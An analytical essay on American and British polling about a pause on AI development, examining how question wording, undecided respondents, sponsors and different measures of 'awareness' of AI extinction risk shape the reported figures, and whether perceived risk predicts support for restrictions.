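Most people had never considered a pause on AI before a pollster brought it up. Rethink Priorities warned in its 2023 report that it might be measuring "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. It estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, its survey of about 5,600 adults, found that the share was 56 per cent in early 2025. Many answers about a pause were probably improvised, although people can have a firm view on something they seldom worry about.

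A "don't know", "neutral" or "no opinion" option lets people without a view avoid inventing one. In YouGov's polls, about a fifth chose "don't know". In Rethink Priorities' survey, only 4 per cent were unsure, because most of those without a view evidently chose "neutral". For its statements about moral concern for AI, the AIMS survey offered six degrees of agreement and disagreement with no neutral point, and a separate "no opinion" option at the end (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*).

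Leaving out undecided respondents can considerably raise the reported support for a pause. AI Impacts, a research group that collects American polls on AI, lists two YouGov results for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In one, 56 per cent supported the pause and 20 per cent opposed it, leaving 24 per cent undecided. In the other, 80 per cent supported it and 19 per cent opposed it, leaving almost nobody undecided. Removing the undecided from the first result would raise support to 74 per cent, which could account for 18 of the 24 points between the two results. Something else must have differed too, since strong supporters were nearly twice as common in the second.

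The undecided may not divide in the same way as everyone else once they learn more. The AI Policy Institute asked about slowing AI down using two different wordings. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72 per cent were in favour both times, but opposition was 8 per cent with the shorter wording and 15 per cent with the more detailed one. Similarly, in YouGov's April experiment, frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, but more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. People who know little about the subject may mostly be potential opponents who haven't yet heard the case against a pause, though frequent users also differ from everyone else in other ways.

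The choice between "agree" and "support" seems to matter less. Rethink Priorities did not vary the wording of the pause question in its April poll, but in June 2023 it tested both words with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. According to PauseAI, 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 58 per cent supported it, while 26 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent opposed it. The neutral share was 12 per cent with "agree" and 18 per cent with "support". The statement does not propose a pause, so these figures can only suggest a similar result for a pause question.

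### Who pays for the poll

Many of these polls come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits like the ones in its polls, and the Observatory exists to raise awareness of extinction risk. AI Impacts describes the AI Policy Institute as "a pro-caution advocacy organization" and adds that Rethink Priorities and Data for Progress may have agendas too.

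A sponsor can influence a result by choosing a favourable wording, publishing only the questions that went well, or describing the answers generously. In the April 2023 surveys, the highest figure came from YouGov, which had no obvious stake in a pause, and the lowest came from the Observatory, so interested sponsors did not get the highest numbers. But the Observatory did describe its answers generously when it reported the result, counting everyone who said yes or maybe as "support".

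Sponsors with a stake in the debate also publish results that don't help the campaign for a pause. For example, the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban. Rethink Priorities states who funded its poll, how it recruited people, what it paid them and how it weighted the answers. Checking such disclosures is more useful to readers than guessing at sponsors' motives.

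### Does support exceed opposition whatever the wording?

Defenders of these polls reply that the exact percentage does not matter, because more people support a pause than oppose it however the pollster asks. Elsey and Moss make this argument about their own result and YouGov's. Readers can use the table to test it on a wider set of questions. The last column shows supporters as a percentage of those who took a side, leaving out everyone who was neutral, unsure or answered "maybe".

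| Question | For | Against | Neither | Supporters among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023: over 1,000 leaders and their fears | 69 | 13 | 18 | 84 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023: same wording | 61 | 19 | 20 | 76 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023: critics' case added | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023: no background | 57 | 22 | 21 | 72 |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April 2023: "some" leaders, and others against | 51 | 25 | 24 | 67 |
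| AI Policy Institute, in AI Impacts: "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49 | 25 | 26 | 66 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023: pause by laboratories | 24 | 39 | 37 | 38 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023: pause imposed by government | 22 | 44 | 34 | 33 |

The reply holds for the first six questions. Even on the least favourable of them, which specifies a pause enforced by law, supporters outnumber opponents by about two to one. The results of both Observatory questions contradict it. They should count for less than the other results because they come from a small sample with no reported weighting, but they can't be left out, especially by people who quote the 56 per cent from the same survey.

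All eight questions also ask about a pause on its own. Offering people an attractive alternative can reduce support far more than any wording change in YouGov's experiment did, as happened when the AI Policy Institute offered those standards as an alternative to its ban. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) at least partly avoids this problem by asking people to choose between accelerating AI progress, keeping the current rate, slowing down and pausing indefinitely, so those who only want slower progress don't have to choose a pause.

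Newer experiments that randomly vary the wording of a pause question are hard to find. YouGov's experiment is more than three years old, and people who have since used AI at work may react differently to a list of worried technology leaders. When asked simply whether they support or oppose a pause, more Americans say they support it than oppose it, but this does not show that they would choose a pause over other options.

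### A short test for a headline figure

A reader who sees that "two-thirds of Americans back an AI pause" can learn a good deal from five checks.

1. Find out which answers went into the figure. "Strongly support" and "maybe" are very different, and some pollsters leave out the undecided.
2. Compare support with opposition. A result of 49 to 25 is a stronger endorsement than 56 to 44.
3. Read the question itself and look for who has to act and what has to stop. If it doesn't mention a law or the government, the figure is not support for a mandated pause.
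4. Check what else people could have chosen, and what they read before answering.
5. Before believing that support has risen, make sure that the same pollster asked the same question and counted the same answers. With only 300 people in each survey, a rise of less than about 8 points may be nothing but chance.

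## What it means to be aware of extinction risk, and how many people are

The premise of the argument from awareness is that few people link AI with human extinction. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a link. Pollsters use "awareness" and "concern" to mean at least five different things, and recent American results range from 16 to 73 per cent.

1. Having heard the claim: a person knows that some experts think AI could kill everyone, whether or not they believe it.
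2. Naming AI unprompted: asked what could cause human extinction, a person thinks of AI without any help.
3. Picking AI from a list: a person chooses it from a set of possible causes that the pollster supplies.
4. Saying one is worried: a person reports concern when a pollster asks about AI ending humanity.
5. Giving a probability: a person puts a number, or a word such as "likely", on the chance of extinction.

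A person can have heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction without being concerned about it, or be concerned without having heard it. An engineer who has read the arguments and rejects them knows the claim but might put the probability at zero. Someone who has never thought about it might say they are "somewhat concerned" because the possibility sounds alarming.

Pollsters rarely ask whether people have heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The closest substitute is a question that Public First put to 2,064 American adults for Politico in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. About three-quarters therefore had an opinion on the leaders' motives, but some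 may have learned of the warnings from the question.

### Naming AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory has the longest series of surveys on unprompted awareness. It asks people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", from most to least probable. Respondents count as aware if they list AI, "robots" or "computers" in any position, but "technology" does not count. The Observatory recruits about 300 people for each survey through Prolific, all adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English.

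The table gives all five results. The margins assume 300 people in every survey and a random sample, which Prolific does not provide.

| Survey | Named AI (per cent) | Margin of error (points) | Rise since last survey (points) | Largest rise to expect from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7 | 2.9 | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12 | 3.7 | 5 | 4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15 | 4.0 | 3 | 5.5 |
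| December 2025 | 24 | 4.8 | 9 | 6.3 |
| August 2026 | 34 | 5.4 | 10 | 7.2 |

Each of the last two results has a margin of about 5 points, but a comparison between them has a larger one, because either survey could be off. For two surveys of n people with results p₁ and p₂, the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For 24 and 34 per cent, this gives a margin of 7.2 points. The latest rise is 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise from 12 to 15 per cent could easily be chance, and the one before it only just exceeds the margin.

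The Observatory suggests, more speculatively, that awareness is now growing about as fast as it did after the launch of ChatGPT. Its figures fit this. The share grew by 1.25 points a month in both the first four months of the series and the latest eight, and by less than half a point a month in between. But the early rise of 5 points is very uncertain, and the true rise could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 10 points.

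The Observatory's author personally guesses that awareness rose in 2026 because AI capabilities progressed faster and a "rogue AI summer" attracted a lot of media attention. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either. Two surveys eight months apart cannot separate the effect of better models from that of news coverage, campaigning or a change in who signs up to Prolific. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act cannot have caused the rise, because Sanders and Casar announced it in September, after the second survey.

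### A British check

Elsey and Moss (2024) asked a larger sample nearly the same question in *British public perception of existential risks*. They surveyed 1,452 British adults on Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024, and weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, sex, region, education and vote. They used a language model to sort the written answers into categories and checked the results by hand. Like the Observatory, they kept answers about technology in general separate from answers about AI.

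An estimated 9 per cent of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58 per cent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42, pandemics at 37, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25. Natural disasters, at 10 per cent, were about level with AI.

The British result is 6 points lower than the Observatory's American figure from three months earlier, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Americans may have been more aware, or the Observatory's figure may have been too high because it wasn't weighted. The British question was also slightly stricter, since respondents had to give the causes "most likely" to lead to extinction, while the Observatory asks for events that could lead to it.

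### Hard cases

The Observatory's count puts some people in the wrong group, at least if "aware" has its everyday meaning. A person who knows the claim well and rejects it has no reason to list AI, so the Observatory counts them as unaware. Many of the 26 per cent who told Public First that the warnings were marketing would probably be miscounted this way. Someone who writes "robots" because they remember a film counts as aware, even if they have never heard an expert discuss the danger. Such answers are plausible, since 3 per cent of Americans picked a zombie apocalypse and 2 per cent an alien invasion when YouGov offered them a list of possible causes in 2025.

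The count also excludes people who take the danger from AI seriously but think three other causes are more likely, people who write "technology" and mean AI, and people who fear a permanent loss of human control that leaves everyone alive. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may also think of AI but not mention it for fear of looking silly.

Readers of the December 2025 results raised two of these objections with the Existential Risk Observatory: participants might know the claim but rank other dangers higher, and a place in the top three is weak evidence of how likely someone thinks extinction is. Someone who lists AI might put the chance at 20 per cent or at one in a million. The Observatory's author agreed with both points but doubted that either had much effect. The author replied that most people see human extinction as extremely unlikely, "almost absurd", and that very few have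 three other serious extinction worries that would push AI off the list.

The evidence for this reply is mixed. When YouGov let people pick up to three causes, those who gave an answer picked about 2.3 on average, so at least a third of them must have picked fewer than three. For those people, the limit was evidently not what kept AI off the list. But 56 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans picked climate change, while 12 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans picked AI. Democrats may have been using a pick on climate change that some Republicans had free for AI. Elsey and Moss suggest the same explanation for a result that surprised them: voters for Reform, a right-wing British party, tended to be the most likely to name AI and were much less likely than others to name climate change.

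The Observatory calls the method rough because some participants do not take every question seriously and some contradict themselves. The author therefore does not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself and relies more on the trend. That is reasonable as long as the errors stay about the same from one survey to the next. For example, if one in twenty participants in every survey writes "robots" with a film in mind, each survey's figure is too high, but the rise between surveys is still real.

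### Who answers on Prolific

A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned against drawing conclusions from unweighted Prolific data, because the platform's users are "quite liberal and quite educated". The reader said 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Education may not matter much. Elsey and Moss found no clear link between a person's education and naming AI, although their data are British. Politics seems more likely to matter, because concern has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were.

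Suppose, very roughly, that liberals outnumber conservatives by 74 to 26 on a panel, while the public splits evenly. By YouGov's figures, worry would then have risen since 2023 by about 14 points on the panel and 9 among the public. If unprompted awareness followed the same pattern, the Observatory's series would overstate the rise in public awareness by about half.

Unprompted awareness may not follow that pattern. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to pick AI from YouGov's list in 2025, and the British voters most likely to name it were on the right. A liberal panel could therefore make unprompted awareness look lower than it is. The Observatory could resolve much of this uncertainty by weighting its answers by past vote.

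### Picking AI from a list

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov surveyed 1,128 American adult citizens in August 2025. Respondents could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list of eleven, or give another. Robots and AI came fifth, with 16 per cent, behind nuclear war (55), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). Among adults under 30, 21 per cent picked robots and AI, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

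In Britain, 17 per cent picked AI from a YouGov list in 2023, while 9 per cent named it unprompted a year later. One would expect the list to produce the higher figure, since it reminds people of a danger they might have forgotten. In the United States the order was reversed. 16 per cent picked AI from YouGov's list, and four months later 24 per cent of the Observatory's participants named it without a list.

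Awareness may have grown during those four months. The Observatory also asks for three answers, which gives AI more chances to be named than on YouGov's list, where people typically picked 2.3. If everyone had made three picks and AI's share of them had stayed the same, YouGov's figure would have been about 21 per cent. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also be because the Prolific sample thinks about AI more than the public does.

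### Saying one is worried

Far more people say they are worried about AI ending humanity when asked than think of it unprompted. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June, when 16 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat (YouGov, 2025).

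Worry was therefore slightly lower in mid-2025 than in early 2023, but unprompted awareness doubled from 12 to 24 per cent between April 2023 and December 2025. Perhaps two years of news made AI come to mind more readily without making people more afraid of it. A campaign could raise one of these measures without changing the other.

The worry question is also ambiguous, because some people may answer according to how likely extinction seems and others according to how terrible it would be. In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 41 per cent were concerned. This figure should be higher than the one for AI alone, because it should also include people who fear nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. But it was no higher than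 the 43 per cent for AI alone in June 2025, which suggests that many people respond to whichever danger the pollster mentions rather than from a settled view.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 73 per cent of adults were concerned (38 per cent very and 35 per cent somewhat) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is much easier to agree with than a statement that AI will end the human race, because a threat need not come true. The news that summer probably raised the figure too, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Quinnipiac's result for all adults is 12 points above YouGov's September figure for liberals, who were the more worried side.

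People also tend to accept extinction as a concern when a pollster offers it among several. In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, analysed in full in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a short account of superhuman AI and then judged whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop it. For the potential extinction of humanity, 66 per cent said it was. Between 61 and 66 per cent said the same of each of the other five, which included concentration of power and changes to human values. Because the results are so close, the 66 per cent may reflect general unease about superhuman AI more than a specific belief about extinction.

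That answer varied greatly with people's knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette sorted people by how accurately they could say what current AI can do. Of those with high scores, 79 per cent called extinction a good reason, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. Low scorers were also less likely to call several of the benefits a good reason to develop AI. People who know little about AI may find the extinction claim harder to believe, or they may have weaker opinions on the whole subject.

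### Giving a probability

Summaries of people's probability estimates can be as misleading as summaries of their worry, even though probabilities look more exact. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated an average of 26 per cent, a median of 15 per cent and a most common answer of about 1 per cent. It also estimated that about 13 per cent of adults would say exactly zero.

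All of these figures can describe the same set of answers. If ten people say 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90 per cent, the most common answer is 1 per cent, the median is 15 and the average is 26. A newspaper could report that "the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction" or that "the typical answer is one in a hundred", and neither would be false.

Answers were very different when Rethink Priorities offered a verbal scale instead of asking for a percentage. From its April 2023 survey, it estimated that 66 per cent of adults would call extinction "not at all likely". Part of the difference comes from the time frame, since Rethink Priorities asked in April about the next 10 and 50 years instead of the period to 2100. But some people probably also say "not at all likely" about a chance they would put at 5 per cent if they had to choose a number. Rethink Priorities warns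 that people who answer in percentages may not have a good grasp of what the percentages imply.

The Observatory has also asked for probabilities, but it prefers its list of three because many participants gave a number, sometimes a high one, without showing any sign of having seen a danger from AI. In its first study, 500 American and Dutch participants put the chance of extinction from AI within a century at 13.5 per cent on average before they saw any media items. Rethink Priorities found an average about twice as high a few months later, although both studies recruited from Prolific. The Observatory adds that its two measures have usually moved in the same direction.

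More recent polls describe the risk in words rather than percentages. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely in a survey that ended on 3 June. In Public First's September poll, 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a "significant" risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The total of 63 per cent is more than twice Jain's figure, but a risk can be moderate at a much lower probability than an outcome needs to be likely. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent could call the risk moderate and still deny that extinction is likely.

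The table shows how much the answers differ between measures. For concern that AI will end the human race, it uses YouGov's June 2025 result because the September 2026 figures above are for liberals and conservatives separately, not the public as a whole.

| What people did | Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named AI unprompted, United States | Existential Risk Observatory | August 2026 | 34 per cent |
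| Named AI unprompted, Britain | Elsey and Moss | July–August 2024 | 9 per cent |
| Picked AI from a list | YouGov | August 2025 | 16 per cent |
| Said they were concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | June 2025 | 43 per cent |
| Said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 73 per cent |
| Called extinction from AI likely | Jain | May–June 2026 | 27 per cent |
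| Saw at least a moderate risk | Public First, in The Express Tribune | September 2026 | 63 per cent |
| Gave a probability of extinction by 2100 | Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | Median 15 per cent |

### How much awareness is left to raise

One reader of the Observatory's December 2025 update argued that if a quarter of Americans already placed AI among their top three causes of extinction, the work of raising awareness was "just about accomplished". This makes sense if awareness means having heard the claim that AI could cause extinction. For every person who names AI unprompted, there must be others who know the claim but doubt it, or who did not think of it in time.

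The Observatory judges success by a harder standard, which is majority support for regulation aimed at extinction risk. Awareness by its measure could still rise a lot, since two-thirds of its participants did not name AI even in August 2026. But some of them have presumably heard the warning and dismissed it. A campaign would have to change their minds, which is harder than informing people who have not heard it.

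Even people who believe the danger is real may give it little weight in politics. In Jain's survey, 6 per cent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not list AI, while only about 2 per cent called extinction likely and listed AI.

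## Whether people who fear AI more want a pause more

The argument from awareness holds only if people who link AI with human extinction support a pause more than others do, and support it because of that link. In its August 2026 update, the Existential Risk Observatory wrote that aware people, and some unaware people, had often supported a government-mandated pause in its past studies. "Often" could mean a third of them or nearly all. Finding out would require a cross-tabulation, a table that shows support separately for aware and unaware people.

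Neither that update nor the Observatory's December 2025 post, which made the same claim, includes such a table, although the data for both are available on request. The Observatory's April 2023 report cross-tabulates only the two pause questions. Before seeing any media items, 70 per cent of the participants who wanted laboratories to pause also wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. About 85 per cent of those who rejected a pause by laboratories also rejected a government one. It is not known how many of the participants who wanted a pause had named AI as a possible cause of extinction.

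### How many unaware people must support a pause

Even without a cross-tabulation, the totals set a minimum for support among the unaware. Suppose a share s of the population supports a pause and a share a is aware. At most a can be both aware and in favour, so at least s − a must be in favour without being aware. The unaware make up 1 − a of the population, so the share of them who support a pause is at least

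(s − a) / (1 − a).

In April 2023, 12 per cent of the Observatory's participants named AI and 22 per cent said yes to a government-mandated pause. At least 10 per cent of participants must therefore have said yes without naming AI, which is 11 per cent of those who did not name it. If "maybe" counts as support, the total rises to 56 per cent and the minimum among those who did not name AI rises to 50 per cent.

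The table applies the same formula to later polls. Each of those rows combines two different samples, so its result is approximate. All figures are percentages.

| Supporters | Aware or worried people | Minimum support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 22 said yes to a government pause (Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023) | 12 named AI unprompted (same survey) | 11 |
| 56 said yes or maybe (same survey) | 12 named AI unprompted (same survey) | 50 |
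| 67 favoured a temporary pause (Verasight, July–August 2025) | 16 picked AI from a list (YouGov, August 2025) | 61 |
| 68 supported the Sanders and Casar proposal (Common Dreams, September 2026) | 34 named AI unprompted (Existential Risk Observatory, August 2026) | 52 |
| 68 supported the Sanders and Casar proposal (same poll) | 63 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (Public First, September 2026) | 14 |
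| 21 chose a ban over mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 34 named AI unprompted (Existential Risk Observatory, August 2026) | 0 |

People evidently do not need to think of AI as a cause of extinction to support a pause. If the likely voters polled on the Sanders and Casar proposal in 2026 were about as aware of extinction risk as the Observatory's participants, at least about half of the unaware voters must have backed it. If only 20 per cent of the voters were aware, at least 60 per cent of the unaware voters must have done so.

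This conclusion is weaker under other definitions of "support" or "awareness". Only a fifth of voters preferred a ban to mandatory standards, so all of them could have been aware of extinction risk. If awareness means seeing at least a moderate risk, nearly all supporters of the Sanders and Casar proposal could have been aware too.

The totals also don't show whether aware people are more likely to support a pause. With 34 per cent aware and 68 per cent in favour, support could have been 100 per cent among the aware and 52 per cent among the unaware. It could also have been 68 per cent in both groups, in which case awareness made no difference. The totals would also fit support of 6 per cent among the aware and 100 per cent among the unaware, though that is very unlikely.

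The minimum level of support among the unaware limits what an awareness campaign could gain. If at least 52 per cent of them already support a proposal, making them aware can convert at most the other 48 per cent. Raising awareness by 10 points would add no more than about 5 points to total support, unless the campaign mainly reached opponents. A campaign could have gained more in April 2023, when at most a quarter of the unaware plainly supported a government pause.

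### Perceived risk and support in the same people

A better test uses the same people's answers about both risk and policy, as Bullock and colleagues did with the 2023 AIMS survey. They measured perceived risk by averaging each person's agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm them personally, people in the USA and future generations. They did not measure unprompted awareness.

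The measure of support for slowing AI combined three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. The measure of support for bans combined three others, about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in robots or AIs. None of the six statements mentions a temporary pause.

People who perceived more risk were much more likely to support both kinds of policy. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing and 0.64 with support for bans, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly. Squaring these correlations shows that perceived risk by itself could statistically account for 36 per cent of the variance, or spread, in support for slowing and 41 per cent for bans.

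Some of this link might arise because, for example, older people both worry more and favor restrictions more. Bullock and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate how support differs between people who perceive different amounts of risk but are alike in age, sex, income, education, race, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself.

The results are standardised coefficients, which measure differences in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing and 0.59 in support for bans. On the seven-point scales, a person whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher would score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing and almost 1 point higher on support for bans.

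Bullock and colleagues added the variables in three steps. The table shows how much of the variance in support the model explained at each step.

| Variables in the model | Slowing (per cent) | Bans (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, politics and exposure to AI | 8 | 6 |
| The same, plus trust | 28 | 20 |
| The same, plus trust and perceived risk | 46 | 46 |

Perceived risk was added to the model last, so it was credited only with variance that the other variables had not explained. It still explained another 18 percentage points of the variance in support for slowing AI and 26 points for bans. More than half of the variance remained unexplained, so many people must support restrictions more or less than their perceived risk and trust would predict.

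### Trust, age, sex and politics

People who trusted AI technologies more were less supportive of both slowing and bans, with coefficients of −0.18 and −0.16 in the full model. Trust in AI companies was also associated with less support for slowing (−0.14), but it no longer had a clear effect on support for bans once the model included perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may reduce support mostly because people who trust them see less risk.

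Trust in government, by contrast, went with more support for slowing AI (0.16) and for bans (0.12) among people with the same level of trust in companies and AI. The raw correlation between support for slowing AI and the single question on trust in governments was negative (−0.28), because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI. The positive association is partly about competence, since two of the three questions in the government index asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

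In a 2026 Pew survey, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. If the 2023 pattern still holds, some people who fear AI will hesitate to support a mandated pause because they doubt that the government could run one. A campaign about extinction would not remove that doubt. The coefficients are small, though, and distrust of companies should increase support, since 59 per cent had little or no confidence in them to develop AI responsibly.

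Older people and women were slightly more supportive of both slowing and bans. Education made no difference. Conservatives were a little more favourable to bans than liberals, but this difference faded once the model included perceived risk, and politics had no effect on support for slowing. The political results may be out of date, since Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast, although the gap varies between polls.

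### Is it extinction, or harm in general?

Only one of the four statements about risk concerns extinction. It had the lowest average agreement, 3.86, and was the only one below the midpoint of 4. Someone who strongly rejected the idea of extinction but strongly agreed with the other three statements would score 5.5 for perceived risk, well above the average of 4.56. The regressions therefore show that people who expect harm from AI, though not necessarily extinction, want to restrict it.

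The four answers were also closely related. Bullock and colleagues report a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between the statements. Most people who agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction also agreed that it might harm them, their country and future generations. Splitting the index would therefore help only somewhat, because few people would have feared only extinction.

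Rethink Priorities separated extinction from other worries about AI in its April 2023 poll. Its model of support for a pause included how likely people thought AI was to cause extinction within 50 years, how much they worried about AI in daily life, and whether they expected it to do more good or more harm, with controls for demographics and party. Each of the three was independently associated with support, so among people with the same daily worry and general expectations, those who thought extinction more likely were more supportive of a pause.

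This is better evidence for the argument from awareness than the AIMS regressions, but it is still only a correlation, and the pause question did not mention the government. When Rethink Priorities asked about regulation by a federal agency, support was still positively associated with expecting extinction, but the association was no longer robust. People who expected more good than harm from AI were clearly more likely to oppose regulation, and they were especially likely to oppose a pause too. Rethink Priorities suggests that the question about good and harm may capture many concerns at once.

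Differences by age and sex also suggest that fear of extinction is far from the whole explanation of why people support a pause. In the same poll, the oldest adults were the most supportive, although belief that extinction from AI was at all likely declined with age. Women were more supportive than men, but also more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Something other than fear of superintelligence must make these groups more supportive on average, though the people who fear extinction could still be the most supportive within each group.

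### Three explanations for one correlation

The simplest explanation is that believing AI could kill everyone makes people want the government to pause its development. If so, a campaign that spreads this belief should increase support for a pause.

Alternatively, a general distrust of AI and its makers may cause both fear of AI and support for a pause. A person who dislikes the technology and thinks its makers are greedy will readily agree that it is dangerous and that the government should restrict it. Telling such people about extinction risk would add little support, because they already want restrictions, and telling everyone else might not make them distrustful.

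If perceived risk and support for bans were correlated only because distrust causes both, their correlation in a simple linear model would be the product of distrust's correlations with each. To produce the full correlation of 0.64, distrust would need a correlation of about 0.8 with both. That is very high for attitudes measured in a survey, so distrust alone probably does not explain the whole relationship. But correlations of 0.6 would produce 0.36, more than half of the total.

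The AIMS results are consistent with distrust playing a large role. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model, the coefficients for trust in AI shrank by half or more, from −0.37 to −0.18 for slowing and from −0.39 to −0.16 for bans. Trust and perceived risk evidently overlap a great deal. Controlling for trust should remove some of the influence of distrust, but questions about trusting chatbots or game-playing AI will leave out much of what people dislike about the industry.

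Many people distrust the companies that build or use AI. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78 per cent of adults thought AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were encouraging it to gain more power for themselves. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025.

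General attitudes to AI also predict whether people want more regulation. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Its topline report shows that this share ranged from 43 per cent of people who felt very positive about AI to 83 per cent of those who felt very negative. However, more regulation is a much weaker demand than a pause.

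People may also adjust their fears to fit their policy views. For example, an illustrator who wants AI stopped because it copies her drawings has a reason to tell a pollster that AI could end humanity, since that supports her side. If so, a campaign about extinction would give existing supporters another argument without persuading anyone else. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, people were almost equally likely to accept extinction and each of five very different risks as reasons not to build superhuman AI. That result is consistent with this explanation, but it fits general distrust equally well.

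Part of the correlation may come from acquiescence bias, since people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both perceived risk and support. This bias should affect the measure of support for bans more than the one for slowing, because the ban measure has no opposing statement to offset it. Consistent with this, perceived risk was more strongly related to support for bans, but this could also be because people need to see more danger before they will accept a ban.

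A regression on a single survey can't show which explanation is right. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causes with their data and call for experiments. All three explanations are probably true of some people. The Rethink Priorities result makes it likely that fear of extinction independently adds to support for a pause, but distrust and general pessimism could easily add more.

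### Why people who do not think of extinction want AI slowed

YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens in May 2026 how worried they were about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on. The answers divided almost evenly between very worried (25 per cent), somewhat worried (26), slightly worried (25) and not worried at all (24). Of the very worried, 74 per cent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 48 per cent of the somewhat or slightly worried and 35 per cent of those not worried at all.

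People can be pessimistic about AI without wanting a pause, and YouGov did not report how job worries related to views on the pace of AI. In this poll, 71 per cent of people said AI was moving too fast, while 51 per cent were very or somewhat worried about their family's jobs. Even if all the worried people thought AI was moving too fast, 41 per cent of everyone else must have thought so too, and the true share could be higher. People can therefore hold this view without being seriously worried about their family's jobs, just as they can hold it without being aware of extinction risk. Slight worry could still be part of the reason for many people.

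Neither worry about jobs nor fear of extinction can explain why older people are keener to slow AI down. Young adults were more likely than older ones to worry about their family's jobs, and 60 per cent of those under 30 were very or somewhat worried. But 64 per cent of under-30s said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Younger adults had also been more likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction in YouGov's 2025 poll.

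Doubts about who will benefit fit the age pattern better. Someone who expects AI companies to keep the benefits has little to lose from a pause. In the May 2026 poll, 45 per cent of adults under 30 thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would create economic gains for everyone, compared with fewer than a third of those aged 45 and over. Among all adults, 64 per cent thought such gains unlikely, and 69 per cent of that group were pessimistic about AI.

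People may also worry about other people's jobs. In August 2025, YouGov found that 62 per cent of adults expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, while 7 per cent expected the reverse. Only 22 per cent of employed people were very or fairly worried about their current job. Someone who feels secure at work can still want AI slowed for the sake of their country or their children.

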